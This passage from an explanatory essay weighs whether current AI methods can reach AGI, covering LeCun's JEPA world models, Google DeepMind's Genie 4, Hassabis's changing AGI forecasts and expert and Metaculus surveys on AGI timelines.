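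Critics also object to how much data AI systems need. In November 2026, LeCun pointed out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while car makers have billions of hours of driving data and still have no car that can drive itself everywhere. A reader quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) replied that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training. That is a fair point, but 17 years at 14 waking hours a day is about 87,000 hours, and a billion hours of data is more than 10,000 times as much.

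A better reply is that a company can train a system once and copy it into every car. Needing a lot of data keeps a machine from becoming good at a task only when that data doesn't exist, as with a rare disease, a new law or one firm's peculiar way of doing its accounts. Much skilled work involves cases like these. Models can often learn from a few examples in a prompt, but it is unclear how far that ability extends and whether what they learn lasts.

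The third gap is in models of the physical world. LeCun said in Davos that he couldn't imagine an agent working unless it could predict the consequences of its actions. Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that a language model can learn to make such predictions in a small, simple world, but they provide little evidence about whether it could do so for physical objects such as wet plates and loose screws.

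### Why others expect small changes to be enough

R&D World quotes Brockman's prediction that AGI will arrive within the next couple of years and will still be uneven, but will be able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. The prediction excludes physical work, so clumsy robots aren't evidence against it. Kahn reports that Amodei predicted in Davos that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and do Nobel-level research in several fields within two. The first deadline is January 2027. METR found that people still controlled the research at Amodei's company, which makes it unlikely that he will be right.

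One argument for this optimism is that small changes have closed large gaps before. Early language models were bad at arithmetic and at problems with several steps. Letting them write out their reasoning, and rewarding reasoning that led to correct answers, improved them a lot without requiring a different kind of machine. Keeping better records might do the same for memory. This is reasonable, but arithmetic was an easy case because a computer can check the answers. It's harder to score whether a model has learned the right lesson from its first three months in a job.

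Another argument is that AI can help find whatever is missing. If AI doubles the speed of research, as it seems to have done at Anthropic, a breakthrough that would have taken ten years might take five. But the models are weakest at judging which research is worth doing, and searching for an unknown idea relies heavily on that judgement.

Some people who once seemed to be on the optimists' side disagree with them. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his well-known essay "The Bitter Lesson" that methods that make the most of growing computing power beat those that rely on human knowledge. He later praised Marcus for being the first to argue that language models are limited. This seems consistent with the essay, although R&D World presents it as a reversal. Language models learn mostly by imitating what people have written, and Sutton wants machines to learn from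 their own experience.

### Predicting what matters

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models, which predict the consequences of actions. He calls his method a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

Imagine a video of a car turning at a junction lined with trees. Many video models learn by predicting every detail of the next picture, including the leaves, although nobody can predict how leaves will flutter. A JEPA predicts a summary of the next picture instead. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* describes this as capturing the essentials of a scene without reconstructing its details. In simplified form, training reduces this error:

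error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

- x is what the camera sees now, and y is what it sees a moment later.
- E is the encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers.
- a is the action taken in between, such as turning the wheel.
- P is the predictor, which guesses the later list from the earlier one and the action.
- The bars and the square mean "subtract the two lists, square each difference and add them up".

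The encoder can leave out the leaves, since ignoring them makes the later list easier to predict. But it could also produce the same list for every picture, which would bring the error to zero without the system learning anything. LeJEPA, a version that LeCun and Randall Balestriero introduced in November 2025, prevents this by adding a penalty unless the lists for different pictures are spread out in a bell curve that looks the same from every direction.

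A robot can use the finished model to plan. It encodes a picture of the goal, tries different series of actions in the predictor, and chooses the one that should bring it closest to the goal. V-JEPA 2, the model that Meta tested on robot arms in 2025, works this way.

In May 2026, LeCun, Balestriero and David Klindt proved that under certain conditions LeJEPA recovers the real quantities behind its input data, such as an object's position and speed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) explains that the quantities must follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) and that the training data must cover the possible situations roughly evenly. Plans made with the learned quantities are then as good as plans made with the real ones.

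They also tested the idea on a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the training pictures covered the possible joint angles evenly, the model's estimates explained about 95% of the variation in the true angles. When the pictures came from an arm pursuing a goal, and so kept showing similar movements, the estimates explained at most 50%.

The theorem advances understanding of the method, but it also shows a practical difficulty. A robot at work mostly repeats useful movements, so the data that is easiest to collect is the wrong kind. And many things that matter in a kitchen, such as whether the stove is on, don't follow a bell curve. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply in such cases, though the method may still work. Tech Times reports that a second paper from LeCun's group, published within days of the first, found current models of this kind brittle.

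AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that it would start with fundamental research and could not release a product in three months. He predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funding. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, the company wants to build a "universal world model", but LeCun gave no date for its first one. A two-jointed arm and a robot that moves cups are far from a universal world model, so the case for LeCun's alternative still rests more on the faults of language models than on its own results.

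### Generating whole worlds

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. It is also called a world model, but it generates the pictures themselves, which LeCun advises against. A user describes a place in words, moves around in it and can change the weather or add people while exploring. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, a Genie researcher explains that no game engine runs in the background. If a ball rolls when a user bumps into it, that is because the model predicted it would.

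The previous version, Genie 3, produced 24 pictures a second, each based on the ones before it. Jackson (2025), in *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, notes that errors can therefore accumulate. Suppose each picture had a one in 1,000 chance of introducing a lasting mistake, such as a door that moves to another wall. Two minutes contain 2,880 pictures, so the chance of getting through them without a mistake would be

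0.999^2880 ≈ 6%

The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. To have the same chance of staying consistent over an eight-hour working day, it would have to make mistakes about 240 times less often. Real error rates may be quite different, but the example shows why long simulations are hard.

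Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* calls the ability to explore unlimited realistic environments "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI". The idea is that robots and other agents could practise in generated worlds, which would ease the shortage of robot data. In one experiment, the language model Gemini 4 Argon wrote a detailed plan for a robot's task and passed the steps to Genie 4 as captions, and Genie 4 simulated the robot carrying them out. This is much weaker evidence than a real robot succeeding after practising in the simulation. Google DeepMind also lists limitations, including objects that shift or drift over time and difficulty simulating several agents at once.

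TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* correctly objects that creating convincing fake worlds doesn't mean that AI understands the real one, but a simulator can be useful for training without understanding anything, as flight simulators are. It needs to be accurate only where the task requires it. For a robot that practises picking up cups, the simulation needs to stay consistent for only a few seconds, but its friction must be right, and a video can look perfect even when the friction is wrong.

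Genie 4 also relies on language models to plan events and keep a scene coherent. If a later system that combined the two reached AGI, LeCun could rightly say that it needed a world model, and his opponents could rightly say that it needed a language model. The Genie team is modest about the field's progress. In May 2026 it told heise online, "Compared to LLMs, we are in 2021", which was the year before ChatGPT came out (*Like 2021 with LLMs*).

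### What Hassabis and LeCun have said since January

Hassabis has since moved his forecast much closer:

| When he spoke | What he said about AGI | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years away | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years away | 2031–2036 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within 5 years | By 2031 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | By about 2030 |
| June 2026 | 3 to 5 years away, give or take a year | 2029–2031 |
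| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years away | 2028–2029 |

The figures for April and June are from 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), and those for December and May are from Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In nine months, the latest date in Hassabis's range came just over six years closer, though he did not lower his standard for AGI. In January he said AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, and Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports much the same definition in October.

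The new forecast doesn't contradict his view that something is missing, since he may expect researchers to find it sooner. In April he still listed continuous learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as unsolved problems. Tom's Guide reports that he admitted using some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously, which is a reason to treat his dates with some caution. He has also moved from running Google DeepMind to being its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet.

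*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July LeCun again called language models a dead end. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had worked with Claude to complete a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Elon Musk said this showed that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that it was a strange kind of superintelligence that couldn't match an eight-year-old at physical tasks.

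If the proof is correct, it is a remarkable result, but it doesn't refute LeCun. He had said in Davos that language models succeed because language is easy, and that the physical world is the hard part. There is some danger of calling any task "easy" once a machine can do it, which LeCun avoids by naming achievements that would count against his view, such as domestic robots.

At the end of November, the Chinese site IT之家 reported Yann LeCun as saying that training on text alone would never produce human-level AI. Most people can accept that claim, because the leading models also learn from pictures and from their own attempts at tasks. Its article *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* compares his view with Google researcher Tom Zahavy's, who thinks AI needs to run simulations with a virtual body to develop physical intuition. Google wants Genie to provide something close to this.

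### What the surveys asked

Sceptics most often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of the 475 researchers who answered, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) contrasts this with the confidence of company leaders. In it, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggests that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies, which would make both groups poor samples of informed opinion.

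The AAAI published its survey in March 2025, so the answers predate the advances of 2026. The wording has also aged, because training models to reason by reinforcement learning was new at the time, and some respondents may have counted it as a new approach rather than more of the current one. Someone who thought that scaling alone would fail could still expect AGI soon by another route.

The other surveys are about when AGI will arrive by any method, so they don't directly test the claim about present methods. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They gave an even chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. A more recent figure from AI Impacts is 2042. But when AI Impacts asked in the 2023 survey when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the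 answer was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap shows that experts' answers depend heavily on how the question is framed.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026, before Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra came out, and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI must do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, is 2047.

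News reports could easily shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the year depends on AGI arriving this century:

chance of AGI by 2050 ≈ 80% × 50% = 40%

This is approximate, because multiplying medians doesn't give an exact median, but it suggests the panel thought AGI by 2050 was slightly less likely than not.

Two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus show how much the definition of AGI matters. For "weakly general AI", one system must pass a fairly easy Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the math section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The "first general AI system" must meet a stricter standard that includes passing a two-hour Turing test and building a model car.

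| Metaculus question | Forecasters | Median date in late July 2026 | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | About 1,800 | August 2028 | 25 months |
| First general AI system | About 1,900 | October 2032 | About 75 months |

These forecasts were made after Claude Opus 5 was released but before Astra was. Under the harder definition, the forecast date is just over four years later and the wait is three times as long. The two groups of forecasters aren't identical, so the definition may not explain the whole difference. But both groups had the same evidence about AI's progress, and neither question covers whether the machine understands anything or has goals of its own.
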